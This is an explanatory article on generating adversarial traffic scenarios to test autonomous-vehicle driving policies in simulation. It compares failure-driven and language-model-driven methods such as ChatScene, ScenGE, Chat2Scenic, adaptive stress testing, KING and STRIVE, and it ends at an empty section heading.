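# Failure-driven and prior-driven generation of adversarial scenarios for testing autonomous vehicles

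## What separates failure-driven from prior-driven test scenes?

Adversarial scenario generation is the automated design of traffic situations that make a self-driving vehicle's software drive badly, so that developers can find and fix faults before the vehicle encounters the same problems on the road. Most of this work is done in simulators. The situations come from two main sources. Failure-driven generation starts from evidence of how the software under test has failed, while prior-driven generation starts from the general knowledge of traffic in a large language, vision-language or video model, with no evidence about that software. Researchers disagree about which source to trust more, and many working systems use both.

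A simulated crash in *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. Another vehicle drives the wrong way towards a car and is in view before the point of collision. Yet in the first four of the five printed frames, the car steers almost straight and its throttle opens slightly, from 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale that ends at 1. The car brakes fully in the fifth frame, when there is no room left.

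A prior-driven generator has no access to this crash when it produces the next test. Asked for dangerous scenes, it might produce another wrong-way driver, a pedestrian stepping out of a driveway, or a cyclist stopping in the middle of an intersection, and it would produce much the same list for any other car. A failure-driven generator given only the fact of the collision would rerun the encounter with other speeds and distances and keep the versions that end in a crash. Given a diagnosis that the hazard was visible but the car braked too late, a generator could keep the oncoming vehicle and change the buildings and road surface around it, or keep the intersection and require earlier braking. Do and colleagues use both methods.

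### Why these tests run in simulation

Collisions are so rare that ordinary driving data contain very few dangerous moments, such as a child chasing a ball into the lane (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*). Recording enough of these events would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) in *ChatScene*, and nobody can stage this one on a public road with a real child. Closed test tracks help but are expensive. A simulator can repeat the same near-miss a thousand times, with the ball rolling a little faster each time.

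Waymo's robotaxis have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation, according to The Decoder. But they still encounter situations they are not prepared to handle as the service expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### The terms

The *policy* is the driving software under test. It maps what the vehicle observes to steering, throttle and braking. The vehicle it drives is the *ego vehicle*. Some policies are a chain of separate modules for perception, planning and control, while others are end-to-end systems that go directly from sensor readings to control. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, makes this distinction.

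A *scenario* is a full specification of a test episode. Ding and colleagues define it as three sets: the static surroundings (road shape, signs, lights), the starting conditions of everything that moves, and what those things do over time. A scenario also includes the weather but not the driving policy, so two policies can be tested on the same scenario.

Scenarios that share one structure but differ in speeds, gaps and timing form a *scenario family*. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, call this a "scenario template". In their example, the ego vehicle turns left on a straight road while another vehicle goes straight on. Fixing the speeds and the road length turns the template into one scenario. Terms vary widely between papers. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework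 to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use three levels: functional scenarios described in words, logical scenarios with a range for each parameter, and concrete scenarios with a value for each. Zhang and colleagues use base scenarios, scenarios and scenes. The level matters when interpreting a paper's counts. The 100 scenes that Zhang and colleagues test for each base scenario come from five descriptions, each placed on ten routes with two scenes kept per route, so they vary less than a reader might assume from the total.

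A *rollout* is one simulated run of the policy through a scenario. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions change what happens next. If the ego vehicle brakes, the gap to the car ahead grows and the next camera image shows it. An *open-loop* test evaluates the policy's plans on a fixed recording that the policy's actions cannot change. Testing for the wrong-way crash requires a closed loop because the crash results from a delay that builds up over many frames. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) likewise uses complete closed-loop scenarios, rather than isolated situation-action pairs, as the basic unit of training.

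Some papers use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to describe whether the failures a test finds are used in training. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) calls most adversarial stress testing open-loop in this sense because its failures rarely are. This is independent of whether traffic reacts to the car during the test, so a test in which other vehicles respond to the car's braking may still contribute nothing to training.

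### A loss and a generator

A loss L(policy, x) is a number that is larger the worse the policy drives in scenario x. The simplest loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A finer one might rise as the shortest time to collision in the rollout falls. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes, so if the ego vehicle and a wrong-way car are 48 metres apart and each drives toward the other at 12 metres per second, it is two seconds.

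On paper the task is then to find the worst case:

x* = arg max over x of L(policy, x)

Researchers can't search every possible scenario, because scenarios vary in many ways, such as the road layout, the signal states, which vehicles take part, and each vehicle's exact path and timing. Most combinations are also physically impossible or make no sense as traffic. Researchers therefore build a generator, q(x | c), which samples scenarios with probabilities that depend on some information c. Adversarial training adjusts the generator to raise the average loss over the scenarios it samples, and retraining aims to lower that average again.

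The dispute is about what c should contain. If c contains no information about the policy, q(x | c) is the same for every policy, so new driving software gets tests from the same distribution as the old software. This is useful for comparing cars but a weakness when the aim is to find a particular car's faults. Similarly, Parashar and Fan say that the fixed test suites of crash-test bodies such as Euro NCAP give a common baseline for different vehicles but do not stress any one vehicle where it is weak.

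### Four kinds of information

At one end of the range, c is general knowledge alone. The Waymo World Model is a simulator that adapts Genie 3, a video-trained model from Google DeepMind, to road traffic. Waymo (2026) shows scenes that include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The Decoder quotes Waymo as arguing that such general knowledge "allows us to explore situations never directly observed by our fleet". Waymo needs no record of its own software's failures to make the elephant scene.

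Crash records supply real failures, but of vehicles other than the one being tested. Parashar and Fan start from 2,295 crashes in the automated-driving records of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. They drop reports with a redacted narrative, which leaves 1,911. They then keep only crashes in which both parties were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator reproduces those movements easily. This leaves 235 crashes, nine in ten of them at intersections. A language model then turns the written accounts into simulated scenes, but the scheme has no category for driving against the traffic.

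Outcome feedback gives only limited evidence about the policy under test, because a score such as collision or closest distance doesn't show what caused the result. Adaptive Stress Testing is the standard example. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains that this method treats the search for failures as a sequence of decisions and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the most likely failures under a given probability model. In a typical case, the program steers a pedestrian across the road and learns which movements lead to a collision without being too improbable.

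Failure diagnosis also explains what went wrong in the policy's perception, decision or timing. SPHINX examines which parts of the image drove the policy's controls, how uncertain those controls were and how they changed over time, and a vision-language model then identifies the fault. A diagnosis does not have to lead to a new scene. *From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SERA, in which a language model finds patterns in the policy's test logs, such as delayed braking near intersections, and retrieves matching scenes from an existing bank.

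Few systems are purely failure-driven or purely prior-driven. Parashar and Fan adjust their crash-record scenes after each rollout to shrink the minimum gap, which is a form of outcome feedback. ChatScene takes its descriptions from a language model, then narrows speeds and distances towards values that caused collisions and keeps the scenes in which a stand-in policy did worst. SPHINX itself gives each diagnosis to a language model that has to fill in the road and the other vehicles, presumably from general knowledge. If ChatScene's scenes cause more crashes than a rival's, the crash rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the language model's knowledge of traffic or from the selection afterwards.

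### The case for diagnosis and the worry about it

Do and colleagues argue that adversarial scenes should come from a diagnosis of the policy's failures "instead of relying on prior assumptions". They object that a language model using general knowledge can describe plausible dangers, but not necessarily the ones this policy handles badly.

One objection to outcome feedback is that many different scenarios can have the same loss L. For example, two rollouts that end in a collision can have identical losses even though the policy recognised the other vehicle too late in one, and in the other recognised it in time but accelerated with misplaced confidence. A generator that seeks high loss may therefore exploit quirks of the simulator or keep producing one easy kind of crash. Outcome feedback can also provide little information when the generator is weak and causes hardly any failures, or when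 the policy is weak and fails in nearly every scenario.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this ambiguity. It starts with a collision in which another road user's path conflicted with the ego vehicle's route. The generator produced a scenario that ended in a red-light violation when it received only the failure's label, but it kept the original conflict and the collision when it received the root cause. The paper chose this case to motivate its method, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

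The argument from ambiguity is strong against outcome scores, but it does not apply to general knowledge. The case against general knowledge rests on the empirical claim that it is poorly aimed at the weaknesses of the policy being tested. If most policies share a few weaknesses, such as slow reactions to pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vans, a general list of dangers will expose many of them without any diagnosis, but it will miss most of them if each policy has its own.

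One objection to relying on diagnosis is that observed failures reveal only the weaknesses somebody has already seen. Do and colleagues learned from the wrong-way crash because their simulator already included a wrong-way driver. Diagnosing that crash would not suggest testing an unrelated hazard, such as an elephant. Hodge and colleagues explain that ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's intended functions perform inadequately, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. It treats the known unsafe scenarios and the unknown unsafe ones as separate jobs, and a diagnosed failure belongs to the known group. Cao and colleagues accept this limit, since they designed their tool to preserve a failure already found and leave discovery to others.

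*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues that outcome-driven methods that search for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. General knowledge is limited to what people have written down or filmed, but it extends beyond one policy's test log. Hodge and colleagues combine the approaches in a generator that makes variants of the edge cases it has found and also tries new scenes. Part of the dispute then becomes how to divide a limited number of simulator runs between the two.

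### Three uses for a set of scenarios

Much of the disagreement eases once it is clear what the generated scenarios are for. Developers use them to find failures, to estimate how often failures would occur on the road, and to retrain the policy. The best information to put into c may differ for each use.

Falsification is the search for any scenario in which the policy fails, and one is enough to prove a fault. For a safety case, the better measure is *coverage*, the share of the policy's distinct ways of failing that the test set exposes. A thousand versions of the same wrong-way crash may count as only one of these. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists finding the single most likely failure as a separate task from falsification.

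Estimating frequency needs something that neither a diagnosis nor a language model supplies, namely how probable each scenario is in real traffic. Call that p(x). One source for it is a *traffic model*, a model trained on recorded trajectories that scores or samples ordinary road-user behaviour. A generator that deliberately overproduces danger distorts the failure rate, and importance sampling corrects for this by giving each sampled scenario a weight:

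estimated failure rate = average of fail(x) × p(x) / q(x | c)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not. In an invented example, wrong-way drivers appear in one real trip in a million but in one generated scenario in ten, and the policy crashes in half of these cases and nowhere else. Five per cent of the generated tests then end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001 divided by 0.1, or one in 100,000, so the estimated rate on the road is one crash in two million trips. The correction cannot account for crashes in kinds of scene that the generator never produces. It also needs a value for q(x | c), which is hard to obtain for the finished scenario when a language model writes the scene description.

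*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure also accomplishes the other validation tasks, because the process finds individual failures and makes it easy to identify the most likely one. This argument is persuasive when every input has a known likelihood, but less so for a fire or an elephant, since nobody knows how often either appears on the road.

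Retraining has different requirements. *Lamarck's Driving School* observes that replaying natural traffic, training on a graded curriculum and adversarial training differ mainly in how they construct the distribution of scenarios, so the choice of c is central to the method. A scene used for retraining should contain an *avoidable collision*, one that some feasible action by the ego vehicle would have prevented, because otherwise there is no better action to learn. The wrong-way driver is a borderline case. Do and colleagues filter out scenes in which a crash is inevitable and give the example of a vehicle forced to drive into oncoming traffic, yet "Wrong-way Driver" is one of their five test categories. The difference is presumably how much time the ego vehicle has to react.

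Retraining can also make a policy overreact. After meeting hundreds of wrong-way drivers, it may start braking for every oncoming car, even those in their proper lane. A *paired control*, a copy of the test scenario with the hazard removed, would detect this. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that as a policy improves, its remaining failures shift towards rarer situations, where a generator with fixed methods of attack no longer finds them. Earlier diagnoses presumably become outdated too, so someone has to test the retrained policy again to see how it fails now.

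## How does a large model turn general knowledge into a test scene?

A language model can list dangerous traffic situations in seconds, but a simulator needs a program that places each vehicle on a particular map, gives it a speed and sets when it does something dangerous. Much of the work in prior-driven generation goes into translating the described situations into such programs, and many of the errors arise in this step.

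ChatScene (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the system that later work most often builds on or tries to beat. Its scenes are programs in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and run in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) designed the language so that one program describes a distribution of scenes. For example, a line of code can give a speed as a range, and each run draws a new value from it.

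### ChatScene step by step

According to Zhang and colleagues, a language model asked to write a complete Scenic program often produces code that does not run or that calls functions Scenic does not have, probably because few Scenic programs exist for a model to learn from. They noticed that a typical program has four parts: the map and vehicle settings, the behaviour of the dangerous road user, the road layout, and the place where that road user starts relative to the ego vehicle. The settings hardly change, so they built libraries of short code snippets for only the other three parts, with each snippet filed under a description in plain English. To fill the libraries, they cut up existing Scenic examples by hand, had GPT-4 write more snippets in the same style, and checked and corrected the new ones themselves.

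With the libraries in place, ChatScene makes a scene in five steps:

1. The language model describes a dangerous situation. Asked for one on a straight road, it might answer that the car in front brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches.
2. The model splits this into three shorter descriptions: the behaviour (the car brakes suddenly), the road (straight) and the starting position (directly ahead).
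3. A smaller model converts each short description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. ChatScene retrieves the snippet whose own description has the closest vector.
4. ChatScene joins the three snippets and the standard settings into one Scenic program.
5. CARLA runs the program repeatedly, with newly drawn values each time.

The language model's knowledge of traffic shapes the scene through the description and through the snippets that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The model writes no code during these steps.

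### From a sentence to numbers

The sentence about the braking car contains no numbers, but the matching snippet adds three ranges: the speed of the car in front, from 0 to 10 metres per second; the distance from the ego vehicle at which it brakes, from 0 to 20 metres; and the brake pressure, from 0 to 1. The program also picks a random lane at least 50 metres from an intersection.

These values decide whether the scene is dangerous at all. In an invented example, the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second and the car in front at 8. The ego vehicle can stop behind it only if

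gap + v_front² / (2 × b_front) > v_ego × reaction time + v_ego² / (2 × b_ego)

where v is speed and b is braking strength in metres per second squared. The left side is the room available, and the right side is the distance the ego vehicle needs. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 8.3 metres with an instant reaction and 18.3 metres with a reaction time of one second.

| Gap when the front car brakes | Front car's braking | Ego reacts instantly | Ego reacts after one second |
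|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 2 m/s² | no danger | never closer than 10 m |
| 5 m | 8 m/s² | stops 0.7 m short | crash |
| 2 m | 8 m/s² | crash | crash |

The same sentence describes all three scenes. With a 15-metre gap, the test is too easy to be useful, and with a 2-metre gap, braking at that strength cannot prevent the crash. Only the 5-metre gap distinguishes a policy that reacts quickly from one that reacts slowly.

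ChatScene finds such values by trial. It runs 50 simulations for each description on each route. After every ten, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values from runs that ended in a collision, then narrows the range to μ ± σ. If the braking distances in those runs have a mean of 6 metres and a standard deviation of 2, the next runs draw from 4 to 8 metres. Of the 50 runs, ChatScene keeps the two collisions in which a stand-in policy had the lowest overall driving score.

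Filtering the simulations by outcome discards 96% of them. Zhang and colleagues tested the remaining scenes on three policies, one trained with the same reinforcement learning method as the stand-in. On average, the policies crashed in 83.1% of these scenes, compared with 67.6% of the scenes from the best of four other generators.

The stand-in policy also selected the rival methods' scenes, so selection by outcome alone does not explain the gap. But ChatScene had five descriptions for each type of situation, while each rival had one, and it kept refitting its ranges to the crashes. A fair test of the language model's contribution would apply the same refitting and selection to five descriptions written by a person, and the published comparison has no such condition. The policies were also easy to make crash. They received no camera images, only four signals: the distance to the next point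 on the route, forward speed, turning speed, and whether there was a vehicle ahead. Such a policy presumably has little chance of anticipating a pedestrian who steps out from the side.

### ScenGE adds reference texts and traffic

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE. It gives the language model 27 traffic regulations from the US, Germany and China, 100 questions and answers from driving licence tests, and 14 types of pre-crash situation from NHTSA as reference texts. The regulations and test questions describe correct driving, so the model can propose a road user who does the opposite. The pre-crash types are patterns from real accidents, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic.

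ScenGE starts with a harmless scene, such as the ego vehicle driving through a corner. The language model adds one threatening road user and specifies its type, position and behaviour, along with the road type and the state of the traffic lights. ScenGE then puts these values into a ready-made Scenic template.

The second stage alters the surrounding traffic. CARLA adds ten background vehicles and records their paths. ScenGE scores how closely each path is related to those of the ego vehicle and the threatening road user, then picks the four highest-scoring vehicles. It alters 60% of each one's path, centred on the moment when the relation is strongest. The changes are meant to bring the vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, leaving less room to escape, and to move it towards the line between the ego vehicle and the threat, blocking the view, while keeping its motion smooth. In one resulting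 scene, a pedestrian emerges from a hidden position while one car fills the neighbouring lane and another blocks the line of sight. The altered vehicles follow their new paths whatever the ego vehicle does.

This stage takes the ego vehicle's path as an input, so the finished scene depends somewhat on how that vehicle drives, but not on its past failures.

In tests on 800 scenes per method, ScenGE caused collisions in 82.0% of cases and ChatScene in 75.1%. This 6.9-point lead is more informative than the 31.96% improvement reported in the abstract, which matches the percentage-point gap between ScenGE and the average of all five rival methods, four of which scored below 50%. ChatScene was slightly ahead in two of the eight types of situation.

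Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The collision rate fell from 82.0% to 77.4% without the licence questions, to 79.4% without the regulations and to 80.5% without the pre-crash types. Each text seems to help a little, but these figures do not show how the model would perform with none of them. Altering six background vehicles instead of four lowered the rate to 78.1%. The researchers suspect that so much odd behaviour makes the policy drive cautiously.

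The effect was smaller on LMDrive, a policy that uses a large vision-language model and takes camera and lidar input. Its driving score was 87.7 on harmless routes, 83.7 with the single threatening road user and 80.4 with the altered traffic as well. The reported spreads of the last two scores are 4.7 and 5.5 points, so it is hard to tell whether altering the traffic lowered the score further.

### Scenes from crash records

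A test scene can be based on crash records instead of a situation the language model generates. Of the 235 US crashes that Parashar and Fan keep, 104 involve two vehicles going straight at an intersection with no roadworks. To avoid testing this pattern repeatedly, they sort the crashes into 20 clusters by road type, vehicle movements, the presence of roadworks and the wording of the written account, and build one scene per cluster.

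A language model does this in three steps. It rewrites the accounts to describe a crash the simulator can reproduce, turns that description into parameters, and, after a first run, adjusts the parameters to bring the vehicles closer together.

This pipeline is partly failure-driven and partly prior-driven, because it starts from real crashes, but the vehicles in them ran other software. The policy under test is IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead at a safe distance. A situation that caused a robotaxi to crash may be easy for IDM or may never arise. The model also used general knowledge to fill many gaps, such as inventing an account of the crash when the records for a cluster contained no useful one. The prompt gives the model some information about the policy by naming IDM and asking for failures it might plausibly show, such as braking for no reason.

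The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. All 20 rewritten accounts end with the vehicles touching, but in the first simulations only four scenes brought them within 2 metres, the prompt's threshold for a collision. The adjustment reduced the gap in 14 of the other 16 scenes but brought only one more below 2 metres. This is partly because the policy braked early. But in seven scenes the vehicles stayed more than 10 metres apart even after the adjustment, so the dangerous encounter hardly took place.

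*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) handles incomplete crash reports by representing uncertain details as distributions and filling some gaps with default values, so that one report produces many plausible variants of the crash. The test then doesn't depend on a single guess, although someone still has to choose the distributions.

### Programs that do not run

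The most basic failure is a program that doesn't run. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods, all using the language model Gemini 3 Flash, on 123 scene descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, NHTSA crash data and a CARLA driving benchmark.

| Method | Programs that ran | Average time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the whole program, with similar programs as examples | 16.26% | 43 seconds |
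| ChatScene joins stored snippets | 30.08% | 10 seconds |
| Chat2Scenic writes the program part by part | 76.42% | 222 seconds |

Chat2Scenic writes the code for the road first, then the ego vehicle, the other road users, and finally the conditions for starting and ending the test. At each step, the model is given the code written so far, which prevents it from writing parts that work separately but not together. It also retrieves code snippets, but uses them as examples rather than finished parts. In the simplest version, which gave the model no examples or instructions about Scenic's syntax, none of the programs ran.

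The choice of language model matters as much as the method. With the full Chat2Scenic method, three small open models produced no working programs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced one in about one of every seven attempts. These rates will soon be out of date because newer models are much better at writing code.

A program can also pass the compiler, the software that checks and translates code, and still fail to produce a simulation. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) point out in *David vs. Goliath* that a Scenic file containing only comments counts as correct code. They cite an earlier project whose specially trained model wrote code that compiled 99.9% of the time but produced a valid simulation only 58.7% of the time. A program could fail this way if it tries to place a vehicle where there is no road.

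The usual remedy is a repair loop, in which the system runs the code, returns any error message to the language model, asks for a corrected version and repeats. The gains vary. In the work that Bauerfeind and colleagues cite, letting the model debug its own code raised the share of valid simulations by only about 2%, as did switching to another map. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to ten rounds of refinement at each stage when turning 109 NHTSA crash reports into scenes. With one of the two models used, 51.4% of the scenes ran without manual correction. This rose to 77.5% when the system also retrieved documentation and example code for the model to use. The documentation may have helped so much because it shows which function to use, whereas an error message shows only that the one the model tried does not exist.

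### Scenes that run but are wrong

A program that runs may still show the wrong event. Gao and colleagues had a human evaluator compare the working scenes with their descriptions. Chat2Scenic scored 90.65% for the road layout but 58.16% for the moving road users, while ChatScene scored 65.03% for the layout and 7.52% for the road users. *ScenicRules* (2026) reports similar errors when a language model converts collision reports into Scenic programs. They mostly involve complicated positions and behaviours, which are the parts of a scene that make it dangerous.

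ChatScene's low score probably comes from its library. Retrieval always returns the closest snippet, even if none matches the request well. A request for a car that swerves around a stopped motorcycle might return a car that simply brakes, and the resulting program would run without any sign of the mistake. The benchmark is also hard for ChatScene, whose own tests covered only eight types of situation. But a test library has to handle unfamiliar requests to find unfamiliar failures. A system that only joins stored snippets can combine old behaviours with new roads, but it cannot produce a new behaviour. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of snippet libraries, although they measured accuracy, not variety.

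When Bauerfeind and colleagues reused ChatScene's published code, they found that the scene programs often did not match their descriptions, and they had to correct one or the other.

A second source of error is the general knowledge itself. If a crash report describes an unusual road, the model may write down a more common one. Zhao and colleagues counter this by having the model score each possible next word twice, once with the crash report and once without it:

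new score = (1 + α) × score with report − α × score without report

They set α to 0.7. Suppose a report describes a two-lane road. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the word "two" scores 2.0 with the report and 1.0 without it, while "three" scores 2.2 and 2.5 because three lanes are more common in the training data. Ordinary decoding would choose "three". The new scores are 2.7 for "two" and about 2.0 for "three", so the model chooses "two", which matches the report. With one model, this method reduced the error in the number of intersections from 20.2% to 9.2%, and adding the crash diagrams reduced it to 6.4%. The error in the number of lanes remained at 23.9%.

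The same tendency may explain a mismatch in Parashar and Fan's work. They report that 17 of their 20 scenes match the intended road type and vehicle movements. Yet in five of the rewritten accounts, at least one vehicle makes a different movement from the one listed for its cluster. In one, the self-driving car drives straight ahead instead of turning left.

Physically wrong motion is harder to quantify. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Risk* that language models used alone often produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour in dense traffic, because nothing constrains their output to match how vehicles move. Their system takes its basic motion from a traffic model and uses the language model only to make that motion more or less risky.

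Finally, the scenes repeat familiar types. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for five descriptions of each of eight situations. In four of the five descriptions of an obstacle during a turn, somebody stops in the middle of the intersection. All five descriptions of passing a vehicle begin with a parked car that blocks the lane. The request fixed some of these details, but the model's descriptions varied little within those limits. Reference texts may reinforce this repetition, since ScenGE's 14 pre-crash types are by definition accidents that somebody has already classified.

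### The case for general knowledge

Despite these faults, the approach works before anyone has seen the policy fail, which no failure-driven method can do. A regulator may have no access to a manufacturer's software, and a developer with a new policy has no record of its failures yet. Either could still ask a language model for a hundred dangerous situations and have test scenes the same day. The approach also takes little compute. Liu and colleagues report that ScenGE uses 0.024 GPU-hours per scene, less than half as much as the fastest search-based method they timed.

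The scenes can also be reused on other policies. Liu and colleagues restaged two of their situations with a real self-driving vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each and at reduced speed. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden position in 11 runs. In the scooter situation, it did not change course for an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 9 runs. The generator had been developed on other policies in a simulator, so these failures are good evidence that general knowledge can expose faults in an unfamiliar system. They are weaker evidence that a language model was necessary, since an experienced test engineer would probably have thought of a hidden pedestrian too.

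The strongest argument for using a large model is that it can generate situations a search would never reach. A person usually defines the search space by choosing a scenario family and the values that may vary. In a family where the car ahead brakes, the search can try every combination of speed and distance, but none of them contains a cyclist who stops in the middle of an intersection and dismounts, or a motorcyclist who pretends to cross the road and stops at the edge. ChatScene's language model generated both. A log of the policy's failures won't contain such a situation either, unless the policy has already encountered it.

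In an example from Parashar and Fan, a standard test for a braking car varies only the speeds of the two vehicles and leaves out roadworks. Only 9 of their 235 crash records mention a work zone, but the clustering kept these cases separate, and the language model placed traffic cones in the scenes. The policy was good at avoiding cars ahead but often drove into the cones.

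## How does a search find scenes that defeat one particular policy?

To find a scene that defeats a particular policy, a search program runs the policy, uses the outcome, such as how close the policy came to a crash, to change how the other road users move, and then tries again. A language model can suggest that the car in front brakes suddenly, but it can't determine which gap or timing will defeat that policy. Search methods are older than the language-model systems, some of which still use a search to work out the exact movements.

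### The most likely crash

It is easy to force a crash in a simulator that no policy could avoid, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use this example to explain why they look for the most likely crash instead of any crash. They tested their method on a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, but it works the same way for cars.

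The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance x_t, which sets everything random in the scene, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading. A probability model gives p(x_t | s_t), the likelihood of that disturbance in the current state s_t. The search looks for the sequence that ends in a failure and has the largest product of these likelihoods. It learns by reinforcement learning from a reward with three parts:

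- at every step before the end, log p(x_t | s_t);
- at the end, a fixed bonus R if the run ended in a failure;
- at the end, −d if it did not, where d is the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely failure.

Suppose a pedestrian usually crosses the road at a steady pace. The model treats each acceleration as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 metres per second squared. An acceleration a lowers the log-probability by a² / (2 × 0.1²) compared with walking steadily. The bonus R is 100.

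| Accelerations over four steps | Log-likelihood compared with a steady pace | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −2 | collision | 98 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | −8 | collision | 92 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | misses by 3 m | −3 |

The pedestrian gains the same speed in both crashes, but the gentle version is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the abrupt one. The bonus has to be large because, without it, the abrupt crash would score −8 and the miss −3, and the search would rank a harmless run above a failure.

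In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The policy was a version of IDM, the car-following rule, that reacted only to pedestrians already in the road. In one of the three scenes, the search found a crash in which the pedestrian simply kept walking from the pavement into the car's path. Its penalty for unlikely behaviour was only 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 for the crashes in the other two scenes, where a pedestrian turned towards the car and the researchers blame the pedestrian. The likeliest crash was also the most informative in this small experiment, because it revealed a real fault in the policy, which should have accounted for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

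Whether a scene counts as likely depends on the model, however. Koren and colleagues chose the pedestrian's probabilities by hand, and they point out that a real pedestrian's behavior also depends on where the car is and how much attention the pedestrian is paying. The method also takes a lot of computation. Even the faster of their two search algorithms needed between 800,000 and a million simulator steps for a scene with one or two pedestrians and no other traffic.

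### Following the gradient

Trial and error becomes slower as the number of road users grows. A search can save many runs if it calculates how a small change in another car's steering would alter that car's distance from the ego vehicle. The search can then follow this rate of change, called a gradient, towards a collision.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, start with ordinary traffic in the CARLA simulator and adjust the steering and throttle of up to four other cars. A scene lasts 20 seconds with four steps per second, so for four cars the search has to set 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 numbers. KING calculates the cars' motion with a bicycle model, a formula that treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one back wheel. It then lowers this cost:

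cost = average distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest attacker + λ × penalty for attackers close to each other + γ × penalty for attackers near the edge of the road

The weights λ and γ set how much the two penalties count. Only these penalties and the bicycle model keep the scene plausible. The bicycle model prevents cars from sliding sideways, and a scene doesn't count as a success if an attacker leaves the road or hits another attacker. But the cost function has no term for ordinary driver behaviour, so it doesn't penalise driving on the wrong side of the road.

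Moving an attacker also changes what the policy observes and therefore how the ego vehicle drives. KING leaves this second effect out of the gradient, but it reruns the policy after every adjustment, so the next round reflects the reaction. With three minutes of computing per route, KING caused valid collisions in 82.5% of the scenes, compared with 75.8% when the gradient included the policy's reaction. The best of five methods that used no gradient from the simulation reached 68.3%.

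The shortcut also lets KING attack policies that can't be differentiated end to end in the simulator. TransFuser, which drives from camera and lidar data, collided in at least 80% of KING's scenes but in fewer than 20% of CARLA's hand-made ones. The hand-made scenes were the same for every policy, so this gap suggests that adapting a scene to the policy matters a great deal, although the routes and traffic also differed.

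### Searching inside a traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a method that is also designed to keep driver behaviour realistic. Its traffic model represents each vehicle's future movement as a latent vector, a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns these vectors into paths. STRIVE changes the vectors instead of the steering. Because the decoder was trained on real traffic, a small change to a vector tends to produce another ordinary-looking path.

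STRIVE's search brings one vehicle closer to the ego vehicle while penalising unlikely vectors, large departures from the recorded scene, and collisions among the other vehicles. Because the recordings contain no crashes, the traffic model makes a collision hard to reach. STRIVE therefore almost removes the likelihood penalty for the vehicle closest to hitting the ego vehicle and keeps it for the rest, so the traffic model constrains the attacker least.

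The model still seems to help limit harsh acceleration. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that changed one car's acceleration directly. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the attacking cars accelerated at an average of 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the direct search.

STRIVE has no access to the policy's internals, so it fits a latent vector to the policy's latest run and uses that as a stand-in when calculating gradients. It corrects the stand-in as the real policy responds. At the end of the search, the stand-in's path was on average 1.23 metres from the rule-based policy's actual path, about a third of a car's length.

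This method raised the policy's collision rate from 1.2% in the recorded scenes to 27.4%. Most of the head-on crashes and most of those from behind happened under every setting the researchers tried, because the policy could not change lanes. The researchers already knew about this limitation, so the experiment confirms that the search can expose such a fault but doesn't show it finding an unsuspected one.

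### Resampling attacks while the policy learns

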